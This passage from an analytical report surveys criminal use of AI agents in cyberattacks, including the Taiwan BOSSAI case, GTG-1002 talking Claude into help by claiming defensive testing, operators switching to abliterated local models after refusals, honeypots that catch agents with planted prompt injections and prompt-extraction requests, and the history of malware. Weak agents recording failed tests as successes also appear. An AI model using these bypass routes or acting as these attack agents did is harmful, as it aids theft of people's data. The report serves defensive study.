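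*Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an operator with 12 agents, nine of which were active. Some maintained servers or wrote code, while others looked for weaknesses, broke in or produced reports. The agents did not communicate with each other, so the operator often pasted one agent's report into another to continue the attack. This limited the attack's speed to how fast one person could read and copy text.

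The operator aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries, including banks, universities, gambling sites and military systems. The agents collected data from or gained access to about ten of them, in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

The most serious harm was to Taiwan's emergency services. The agents copied ambulance and fire dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, including times, incident types and street-level locations. They also got into at least 18 database tables at a dispatch technology company because the company had never changed a default password. A Taipei fire department platform had left patient data from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video, open to anyone who found it. Acronis' summary lists medical data as stolen,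 but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account establishes only that the records were exposed.

In Thailand, the agents picked out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. In Mexico, the operator compiled about 206,800 phone records with names and addresses, many from wealthy neighbourhoods. The agents scraped about 124,000 more from a directory site, a task that suits them well because it takes more patience than skill.

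### Refusals, false findings and a missed target

BOSSAI's operator would have preferred to use commercial models for everything. These models helped build the infrastructure, but Acronis found that they resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several required proof that the work was legal and stopped when the operator provided none. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures about cyber law.

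The operator fell back on abliterated models running on local hardware. These complied with requests but were weaker and short of computing power. The safeguards on the better models therefore made the attacker less effective but didn't prevent the attacks. It is unclear how easily those safeguards could have been bypassed. Acronis does not know what the better models would have done if the operator had forged a letter of authorisation, and in 2025 GTG-1002 got substantial help from Claude by claiming, without proof, to be doing defensive testing.

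The weaker models often reported flaws that didn't exist and recorded failed tests as successes. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw. Lagonsin reports that more than half of the serious findings from one testing tool were false. The agents also produced more output than one person could read, which made the real flaws hard to pick out from the false ones.

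Some failures came from the operator's own instructions. The operator had given the agents a great deal of freedom and told them not to ask questions. During a search related to Mexico, an agent came across a computer belonging to the Honduran military. Since it couldn't ask whether the computer was part of the assignment, it cautiously guessed that it wasn't and moved on. The operator might well have wanted it.

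False findings are a nuisance to attackers but seldom stop them, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked, for example by trying a password on the account. BOSSAI's operator had to do much of this checking manually, but better-organised groups use software. GTG-50020's workflow tested each finding again for working access before adding it to a report, and GTG-10007's agents tried out their attack code on laboratory copies of the products they were studying. BOSSAI's errors are good evidence about weak models in a clumsy scaffold, but they are less useful for judging what a careful operator can do with a strong model.

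### The funeral trade

Acronis thought money was the most likely motive but could not tell how the operator planned to make it. Within two weeks, Taiwanese investigators came to believe that hackers were selling news of deaths to funeral businesses.

*非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, describes a scheme to sell emergency data to funeral businesses. From April 2026, the suspects allegedly used AI agents to take live dispatch data on people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. They also listened to ambulance radio. Funeral businesses bought the information so that they could reach the family first. The case began in September 2026, when a bereaved family quarrelled with an unlicensed undertaker who claimed that the authorities had sent him. The police arrested him after finding a drug cartridge on him, and prosecutors then traced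 his information back to a group of hackers.

Investigators searched eight locations on 12 and 13 November. A businessman surnamed Su and two suspected hackers are in detention, and a third suspected hacker is out on bail of NT$137,000. No one has been convicted in the case.

*駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026) reports that the Investigation Bureau called the attack system BOSSAI. That makes BOSSAI the best corroborated of the criminal cases, although the bureau's account differs from Acronis's. Acronis was highly confident that one person in the city of Hualien was behind it, while the bureau suspects three hackers and searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. Acronis also found no confirmed access to the national fire agency's login portal, and the dispatch records it saw were not live, but investigators allege that the group broke into the agency's systems and took live data.

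Both could be right, since one person may have run the server while others found customers or worked elsewhere. Acronis' observation lasted 12 days, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026), and the alleged scheme ran for months. Radar Digital also cautions that nothing published so far ties the three suspects to all the attacks abroad.

Selling death notices was not a new business. In September 2025 the same public broadcaster had reported that hackers working with funeral businesses had broken into Kaohsiung's emergency call system. The agents seem to have added reach, since the scheme to sell local death notices shared its tools with attacks on Thai universities and Mexican households.

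### What the cases have in common

| Case | Operator | Model and access | What people did | Known result | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Claude, persuaded that the work was defensive | Chose targets, approved key steps | A few break-ins among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Unknown, after money | Several models | Chose the victim, supplied servers and probably a password | One victim's data encrypted and destroyed | Sysdig, through CyberScoop |
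| GTG-20006, by August 2026 | Suspected Russian state group | Claude | Directed break-ins, adjusted workflows | Hundreds of gigabytes stolen | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, by August 2026 | Suspected members of a criminal collective | Claude, partly on victims' stolen keys | Set broad goals, extorted victims | Millions of card records, data from many companies | Anthropic |
| Honeypot agent, summer 2026 | Unknown | Any model on an exposed server or stolen key | Wrote the instructions | No known victim | Symantec, through Poireault |
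| BOSSAI, from April 2026 | One person or a small group in Taiwan | Mostly abliterated models for attacks, commercial ones for building | Chose targets, carried results between agents | Data or access at about ten organisations | Acronis and Taiwanese investigators |

Most of these agents got in by familiar means, such as stolen keys, default passwords, phishing and flaws that the victim could have fixed. The main exceptions were GTG-10007, which searched for unknown flaws, and GTG-50029, which exploited an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress. The agents' main advantage was that they could try the old methods on many more targets, at any hour, and adapt when something failed. Organisations that nobody used to bother attacking are now much less safe.

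People still did the work that connects an attack to the outside world. They chose whom to rob or spy on, and they found buyers or made threats. Operators are easiest to catch when they do this work, as the undertaker's argument with a grieving family showed.

The known cases are probably not typical. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. Symantec's agent was caught in a trap, BOSSAI's operator left a server full of evidence that researchers could read, and one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the attacks. A careful operator with a good open-weight model and private hardware would have avoided all of these mistakes and been much less likely to appear in the table.

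## How many such projects are there, and will there always be some?

Nobody knows how many malicious agent projects exist. In a study of how to detect attacking agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) concluded that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the size of the threat. Partial counts suggest at least dozens of projects a year on one provider's service, and more likely hundreds. Nearly all the known projects are meant to make money or gather intelligence, and there will almost certainly always be some projects of this kind. It is much less certain that someone will always be using an agent to try to cause a catastrophe.

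### What 832 banned accounts show

The largest count comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only the accounts they knew enough about to match with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore leaves out anyone whom Anthropic banned before they had done much and anyone it never noticed.

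The accounts' users asked for help with a median of 16 different techniques, mostly for preparation. Of the 832, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a network they had already broken into.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is missing. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will work, but Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserved attention, and multiplying would have hidden some of them. For example, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score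 zero.

Because the score is a sum, it does not predict success. An account that scores 60 is more worrying than one that scores 30, but its user isn't necessarily twice as likely to break into anything. A high score does not prove intent either. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces dangerous attack code while experimenting. They would want to flag that case, although the beginner is not running a malicious project.

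The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues also say that a growing number of people are using AI for attacks, but they report only percentages for the two halves, and the percentage could have risen even if the number of attackers had stayed the same.

The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If a company gets better at spotting customers who have broken into someone else's network, it will ban more of them even if their number hasn't grown. Improved models could have had a similar effect. The score includes the model's contribution, so a criminal who made the same request in both halves of the study could have scored higher in the second only because Claude had become more helpful.

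Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed too. Requests for help with finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and requests for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers could have been moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but Anthropic getting better at detecting attacks in progress would produce roughly the same pattern. The safest reading is that some unknown part of the increase is real.

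The number of malicious agent projects behind the 832 accounts depends on what counts as a project. About 80% of the users, or roughly 665, misused Claude Code, which is an agent. If using a coding agent to write malware is enough, there were hundreds of projects. If the agent has to help inside a victim's network, the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement are a better guide. The number of projects may also differ from the number of accounts, because one operator can open several accounts and a reseller's customers can share one. These figures cover only one provider and one kind of crime.

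### Honeypots that recognise agents

A provider can count only the attackers among its own customers, while a honeypot can record any attacker who finds it, even one using a model on private hardware. But it is hard to distinguish an agent from the ordinary scripts that constantly attack machines across the internet.

Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, built a honeypot for this purpose and described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. It looked like a badly secured server that accepted remote logins. They hid prompt injections in its welcome message, some of its files and its replies to common commands. The injections were instructions for any language model reading them to enter a particular meaningless command before continuing its task. A script carries on as before because it does not understand what it reads. A visitor that obeyed was then asked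 to reveal its original instructions.

A curious person might also follow the injection, so Reworr and Volkov measured how quickly each visitor replied. Their own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. The honeypot labels a visitor that follows the injection a "potential" agent, and a "confirmed" one if it also replies fast enough. Reworr and Volkov thought one early visitor was probably a person because it followed the injections but often took more than ten seconds between commands.

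Palisade Research's honeypot project has found very few AI agents. After about three months, its post *Hunting for AI hackers LLM agent honeypot* reported one confirmed agent and seven other potential ones in 7,584,034 contacts. By December 2025, the project's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed, in 16,629,593 contacts, or about one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million contacts. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 operators.

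The ratio makes agents look rarer than they are, because the millions are attempts, not attackers. The busiest address made more than 156,000 attempts. A script tries thousands of passwords, whereas an agent might visit once, look around and leave. The honeypot also imitated only one kind of server. As Reworr and Volkov point out, it would miss sophisticated attackers who choose their targets carefully, and those attackers matter most.

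The tests are also less suited to newer agents. Developers now train models to resist prompt injection, so a newer agent may ignore the hidden message and be mistaken for a script. Many newer models also reason at length before they act, which could make them slow enough to be mistaken for people. Some agents can also tell when they are in a honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one attack agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

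Pasquini and colleagues designed traps that do not depend on fooling the agent. Their decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as passwords, but the agent first has to do some ordinary-looking work, such as writing a short record of the change it is making. Models word and organise such a text differently, and in laboratory tests the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified which of four scaffolds the agent was using in 92% of runs, from signs such as how long it waits before abandoning a slow command. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify the model.

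Identifying the model and scaffold behind each attack could eventually improve the counts. A hundred attacks in a week could come from a hundred projects or from one, and attacks that use different models and scaffolds are more likely to come from different projects. But thousands of unrelated people can use the same popular model and scaffold, so a match does not show that two attacks have the same operator. Pasquini and colleagues have not yet published any counts from the open internet.

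The latest figures come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which runs tens of thousands of decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a visitor to one decoy, which offered tools for AI models. The visitor took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that handed over cloud passwords. It then took 94 actions without a syntax error, and when one way of copying data out failed, it tried another. AWS judged "with moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous agent, because a person would have been slower and a script would not normally be able to use unfamiliar tools. But AWS acknowledged that a carefully written script could have been as fast.

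Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports a bigger and more widely seen number from the same research: attempted attacks on AI systems rose by about 800% in six months. According to Faisal, AWS counted roughly 680,000 attempts to use known flaws in AI software between January and March 2026, and 6.2 million between July and September. These counts show that AI servers have become popular targets, which is relevant to LLMjacking. They don't show how many attackers are agents, because ordinary scripts may have made nearly all of the attempts.

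Counts of malicious "skills", the small add-ons that give agents new abilities, have a similar problem. The security firm ESET examined 900,000 skills in public collections. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of these are tools for attackers, but others are traps for ordinary users who download them by mistake, and one author can publish hundreds.

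The counts are compatible. Agents made up a tiny part of the internet's background attack traffic in 2025, while hundreds of people were misusing them on one company's service. A honeypot waits for strangers to find it, so it is unlikely to catch an operator who has already chosen a victim. It is most useful for catching agents that search widely, like the one that sent Symantec its instructions.

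### Why the number is unlikely to fall to zero

People build malicious agents for many reasons. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money. GTG-1002 was, in Anthropic's view, working for a state. The hacktivist who stole data from European political organisations had ideological aims. ChaosGPT's maker probably wanted amusement or attention. Other people are curious whether an attack agent will work, as many early virus writers were about their programs. Researchers build attack agents to test defences and then publish the code.

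No single measure would discourage all of them. If victims stopped paying ransoms, extortion would become less attractive, but that wouldn't deter an intelligence agency. Arrests frighten local criminals more than they do people who work for their own government. Ridicule might discourage some pranksters and encourage others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a general argument on this variety of motives in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments would try to keep the method secret, but others would leak or rediscover it. He writes that many cities would then be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people with grudges, and even people who just wanted to "see what would happen".

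Bostrom calls the most extreme group, those who would bring civilisation down even if they suffered greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual". They are a residual presumably because fear of punishment, self-interest and ordinary decency stop everybody else. His hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world develops far stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he assumes that the residual exists without estimating its size.

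A large population makes it plausible that there will always be some such projects. Suppose ten million people could set up a working attack agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year for some particular reason. On average, ten people will do it that year, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for any motive common enough to produce several projects a year.

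The claim that there will always be some such projects is safe for thieves in any given year, but for people with much rarer motives it may be true only over decades. If the chance per person is one in ten million, the average is one project a year, and there is a 37% chance that a given year has none. Over ten years, the chance of seeing none falls to about 1 in 22,000.

### Well-meaning people who act alone

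Some dangerous releases come from people who think they are doing good. In Bostrom's story, an opponent of the ban on nuclear physics publishes the secret because they believe the benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each has to judge whether it would help. Even if most of them judge correctly that it wouldn't, the one who most overestimates its value will go ahead.

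For example, suppose that publishing a certain attack agent would do more harm than good. None of the researchers who have built one is malicious or unusually careless, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. If ten of them decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With a hundred, it is over 99%.

People in this position can partly remedy the curse by talking to each other and not acting against the group's judgement. That could help with researchers, but it is useless against criminals, who aren't trying to work out what is best for everyone. The Center for AI Safety applied the term loosely to ChaosGPT, since there is no sign that its maker had weighed the public good and got it wrong. The curse better explains why tools that malicious people can use keep appearing.

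### The chance that at least one project succeeds

A project that exists may still achieve nothing. Let p be the chance that one project succeeds at some particular harm, and let N be the number of projects. Each project fails with a chance of 1 - p. If the projects are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 - p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is everything else:

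1 - (1 - p)^N

If 1,000 projects each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is about 63%.

| Chance of success per project | 100 projects | 1,000 projects | 10,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

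The same percentages recur along the diagonals because, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p. Making each project ten times less likely to succeed reduces the risk as much as getting rid of nine projects in ten. Adding years has the same effect as adding projects. If the chance of at least one success is 9.5% every year, it reaches 63% over ten years.

The formula is most useful for harms so bad that one success would be too many. It adds little for ordinary crime, where the chance of at least one success is already 100% because agents have helped to steal data from many organisations. For such crime, it is more useful to ask how many attempts succeed and how much damage they do.

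Nobody has measured p for catastrophic harm. It may be so close to zero today that even a million projects would make no difference. A thousand copies of ChaosGPT, for example, would have been no more able to destroy humanity than one. The formula doesn't determine p, but it shows that a small chance per project can still produce a large overall risk if there are many projects, so p is worth tracking as models improve.

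It also treats all projects as equally capable, which they aren't. Suppose 999 hobbyists each have a one-in-a-million chance of success and one well-funded team has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5.1%, and the hobbyists add only about a tenth of a percentage point of that. A count that includes every amateur with a jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of this kind of danger. It would be more useful to know how many projects are in the same class as GTG-20006, the suspected Russian group that automated the repair of its own malware.

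### When projects fail or succeed together

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that projects are independent. Most agents rely on one of a few model families, and projects that use the same model face the same safeguards. If those safeguards hold, they stop many projects at once, and if someone finds a way past them, many projects benefit.

Suppose that 1,000 projects all depend on one model. In nine years out of ten, the model's safeguards hold and every project fails. In the tenth year, somebody finds a hole in them, and each project has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A project's average yearly chance is still 1 in 1,000, which gave a 63% chance of at least one success in the table. But the true chance of at least one success in a year is only about 10%, because projects can succeed only in the bad year, when there will be about ten successes close together.

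So when projects share a weakness or an obstacle, the formula overstates how often something goes wrong and doesn't show how bad it is when it does. This gives providers a reason to watch for new jailbreaks and close them quickly. It also makes a few quiet years weak evidence of safety, since the example predicts nine of them.

Projects that use the same tool also share its weaknesses. ARTEX is an open-source agent for penetration testing that criminals also use. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven honeypots that the security firm NebuSec built to run the firm's own code inside any ARTEX agent that attacked them. In laboratory tests on one version of ARTEX, six of the honeypots succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh in all eight of its runs. David warns that this is not a real-world success rate. Still, all projects that run that version without extra protection probably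 have the same weakness.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks to become less alike. A conventional worm or botnet does the same thing on every machine it infects, so defenders can stop all the copies with one patch or detection rule. An agent that adapts at each step may act differently against every victim, so a rule that catches one attack may miss the next. But agents that behave quite differently inside a network can still be subject to the same safeguards. If two of them run on the same model, both can stop working when the provider closes their accounts.

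One project can also affect another's chances of success. As GTG-1002's methods spread, they probably made other attackers more likely to succeed. But defenders who catch one agent may learn how to stop others like it. The formula leaves out both effects, and it's hard to say which is larger.

### How rare are people who want a catastrophe?

Sceptics about the apocalyptic residual have three main replies. People who want mass destruction are extremely rare, so N is small. Few of them are competent, so p is small. Neither number is fixed, because society can prevent some people from joining them and catch others before they act.

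The first reply fits the evidence on agents. In the documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, the operators whose aims are known wanted money, intelligence or political effect, and none is known to have wanted mass death. The openly destructive agents, ChaosGPT and a few accounts on Moltbook, look more like jokes or theatre. Someone serious about mass killing would keep quiet, so the absence of known cases doesn't prove there are none. But thieves and spies keep quiet too, and investigators have found many of them.

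On competence, sceptics can point to Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese apocalyptic cult with trained scientists. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far short of what the cult had hoped to do, and its attempts at biological weapons failed. People drawn to such causes may also be bad at the patient, cooperative work that a very large attack requires.

This reply is weaker if AI can supply the missing competence. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28), so less skilled users could apparently get a lot of worrying help. But the score does not measure success, and the study covered hacking, so it cannot show that an agent would make up for what a group like Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Bostrom's argument also requires more than malicious people, since the technology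 must be destructive enough and easy enough to use. The more destructive a single incident would be, the less easy the technology has to be.

In the third and most constructive reply, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He thinks it is more useful to ask which experiences turn someone into a member, and he proposes that totalitarianism is an important one. In his example, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the young astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković recommends deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements, and he presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a criticism of them.

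A character in a novel is weak evidence for how real people become mass murderers, and Ćirković does not estimate how much his policy would shrink the residual. But he is right that the residual can shrink or grow. He also warns that expanded surveillance and policing, even if well-intentioned, could radicalise more people. If so, the strong policing that Bostrom thinks the world might need could enlarge the residual.

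Prevention does most to raise the chance of a year with no attempts when the group of people who would make one is tiny. If an average of ten people a year would try, halving that number still leaves at least one attempt almost certain. If the average is one a year, halving it raises the chance of a year with no attempts from 37% to 61%. Deradicalisation therefore can't bring the number of fraudsters or spies to zero, but it could make attempts at catastrophe noticeably less frequent.

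The many people who want profit and the very few who want catastrophe also need different treatment. Thieves need banks, customers and a working internet, so they usually avoid attacks that would destroy these, and they will give up if crime stops being profitable. Neither restraint applies to people who want catastrophe.

The two groups overlap somewhat. Bostrom's list includes extortionists because a credible threat of disaster can be worth money, and a threat can go wrong. The ShinyHunters affiliates who claimed to control electric-car chargers in people's homes wanted a ransom, but if their claim was true, they could have endangered strangers to get it.

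The large group can also make the small one more capable. People who want to steal and researchers who want to help defenders both have many reasons to improve attack agents and test them against real systems. Someone with a much rarer aim could download that work once it appears on a public website.

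## What does the history of malware suggest?

The history of malware, or malicious software, suggests that malicious agent projects will outlast any single crackdown. Malware began largely as a hobby and became an industry within about twenty years. New attackers kept using published code long after its authors had stopped, and most police operations reduced attacks for only weeks or months. A few measures did better, mainly those aimed at something criminals found hard to replace. The comparison is only partly discouraging, because agents depend on some things that older malware never needed.

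### Hobbyists and virus kits

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. It got in through software flaws and weak passwords. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made the worm ignore that answer one time in seven. That was far too often, and repeated copies overloaded many computers until they stopped working. The usual estimate of the damage, 6,000 machines or about a tenth of the internet, was little more than a guess. Morris said he had not meant to cause harm. A court gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

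The virus writers of the 1990s were seldom after money either. Sarah Gordon's *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994) presented four case studies, using surveys and interviews by email, by online chat and in person. Stanford University's *Social Implications of Computer Viruses* lists her categories as adolescents aged 13 to 17, college students, employed adults and people who had given up writing viruses. Gordon compared their moral reasoning with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of development, and only the employed adult seemed immature for his age. Four cases can't show how common each type was, but they do count against the idea that virus writers were all the same sort of malicious person. Gordon was still arguing against that idea in *Virus Writers* (1999).

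In October 1993, according to Gordon, researchers knew of about 3,200 computer viruses but had found only 71 of them, about 2%, "in the wild", meaning on ordinary people's computers. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of known viruses would have greatly overestimated it, and the same is probably true of counting malicious agents.

Virus construction kits let people without programming skills make viruses. The Virus Creation Laboratory, which appeared in 1992, let users choose features from a menu and then assembled the virus for them. These viruses were often faulty, and because they shared code, antivirus companies could learn to recognise many of them at once. But a single success with a kit could still cause widespread disruption. In February 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, used a different kit to make an email worm disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova.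 It spread around the world within about a day. De Wit turned himself in and was sentenced to 150 hours of community service.

### The turn to profit

In the early 2000s, spammers discovered that infected computers were useful for sending email. An attacker could control thousands of them as a botnet and rent it out. The same computers held passwords and card numbers, and could host fraudulent websites. Few people had the skills to exploit all of this, so criminals specialised and traded with each other. One wrote the malware, another spread it, and others sold the stolen data or laundered the money.

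Experts disagreed about how far the change had gone. In *Virus writers have girlfriends* (2005), Gordon, who had interviewed over a hundred virus writers, told The Register that it was inaccurate to see virus writing as mainly a way of making money. Her interviews were good evidence about people who were willing to talk to a researcher, but professional criminals had less reason to talk. Ten years later little disagreement remained, and Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) described lonely teenagers giving way to states and to organised gangs with multi-million-dollar businesses.

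Specialisation went further with ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. From 2020 a group called LockBit ran what criminals call ransomware as a service. It leased its malware to "affiliates", who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms with it. Affiliates did not have to write any malware, and could often buy access to a victim's network from somebody else.

Agents went through the same change in about two years, partly because the criminal industry already existed. The first people to use agents for crime could rely on established markets for stolen passwords, proven extortion methods, and cryptocurrency for collecting the money.

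### How Mirai outlived its authors' botnet

Mirai is the best-measured example of many later projects using one published tool. Three Americans aged about 20, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, created it in 2016. It took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that nobody else can use it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* reports that all three pleaded guilty in December 2017. Jha also admitted attacking Rutgers University's network over almost two years, at times keeping staff and students out of an online portal for days. He and White had founded a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Brian Krebs' news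 site.

Mirai was a simple program. It searched the internet for devices that still had a factory-set password and tried combinations from a list of 62 usernames and passwords. Restarting a device removed the infection, but Mirai could quickly return if the owner didn't change the password.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed Mirai's spread with a network telescope, which records all traffic arriving at a large block of internet addresses, in this case 4.7 million. Mirai's search messages were recognisable because a number in them that is normally random always matched the target's address. Chance would have produced about 86 such messages during the seven-month study, but the telescope recorded 116 billion. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, on 1 August 2016, and then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000.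 On 21 September its operators hit Krebs' website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, one of the largest attacks on record at the time.

Nine days later, Jha posted the source code on HackForums, a large English-language forum for hackers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) write in *Booting the Booters* that he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy.

Three weeks later, someone else used the code to cause a bigger disruption. On 21 October a separate Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people lost access to Twitter, Netflix and PayPal that day. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the attacker was also targeting PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services, and had probably disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. The attacker seems to have been someone with a grudge about video games. The researchers found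 no sign that this person had improved the code.

By the end of February 2017, the researchers had identified 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure between groups, along with 48 different password lists. They recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. One person could have run several of the groups, but the operators were clearly not all working together, because Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control servers. Technical effort didn't guarantee success, since one botnet whose operators kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of the 33 by activity.

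One of the more important changes came in late November 2016, when a new version exploited a flaw in home routers. It caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom and briefly took the total number of infected devices to 600,000. By the end of February, the total had fallen to about 100,000. Deutsche Telekom had patched its routers, and infections at Telefónica Colombia had dropped by 98.5%, which suggested to Antonakakis and colleagues that some internet providers had deliberately cleaned up their networks. Competition for the same insecure devices also limited the rival botnets, and Mirai removed competing malware when it found any. Agents that steal data don't face this limit, since several can copy the same database.

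In September 2018 a court sentenced Mirai's creators to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, a light sentence that reflected their help to investigators. By then their code had been public for two years. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) had already analyzed more than 32,000 samples, though many samples can come from one botnet.

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets that The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) describes as Mirai variants. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), and their operators rented some of them out to other criminals. Kimwolf used a method that could infect devices a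 home network normally protects from outsiders. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that several rival botnets copied the method after a security firm disclosed it in January.

Some of this would have happened without Jha's post. An earlier program, BASHLITE, already attacked devices through default passwords, and somebody would probably have improved on it. The release saved dozens of people from having to do that work themselves, at a time when millions of devices were easy to take over. The damage from publishing an attack agent would likewise depend on how much more capable it was than what people could already download.

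### Four months without McColo

Another way to fight malware is to take away the infrastructure that attackers rely on. The classic case is McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to those botnets. On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what was happening on its network.

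Spam fell immediately after McColo was shut down, but estimates of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of spam senders, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts, and thought the lowest estimates probably came from organisations that counted only what got past their filters. Google (2009) saw a 70% fall. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed the drop in mail arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider.

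Spam began to recover within two weeks. By January, Google had measured a 156% rise from the low point, which would put spam at roughly three-quarters of its old level. By the second half of March, it had fully recovered. The takedown had removed the control servers but left the infected computers in place. When McColo regained a connection through another company for a few hours, the computers its customers controlled began sending spam again.

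Disconnecting one company reduced spam for four months. That was a good result for one disconnection, and about as much as anyone could expect, because the spammers still had their customers, their software and a reason to start again.

### Attacks for hire

Collier and colleagues studied police action against "booters", websites that carry out DDoS attacks for paying customers. A month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20, and many customers wanted to knock other players out of online games. The researchers collected five years of data from decoy machines that recorded one common type of attack, and compared this data with the running totals that booters published about themselves. They built a statistical model of weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasons and the general upward trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions.

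| Action | Fall in attacks or spam | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies cut off McColo, November 2008 | About 60 to 70% | Four months to full recovery | Spamhaus, Google, Virus Bulletin |
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
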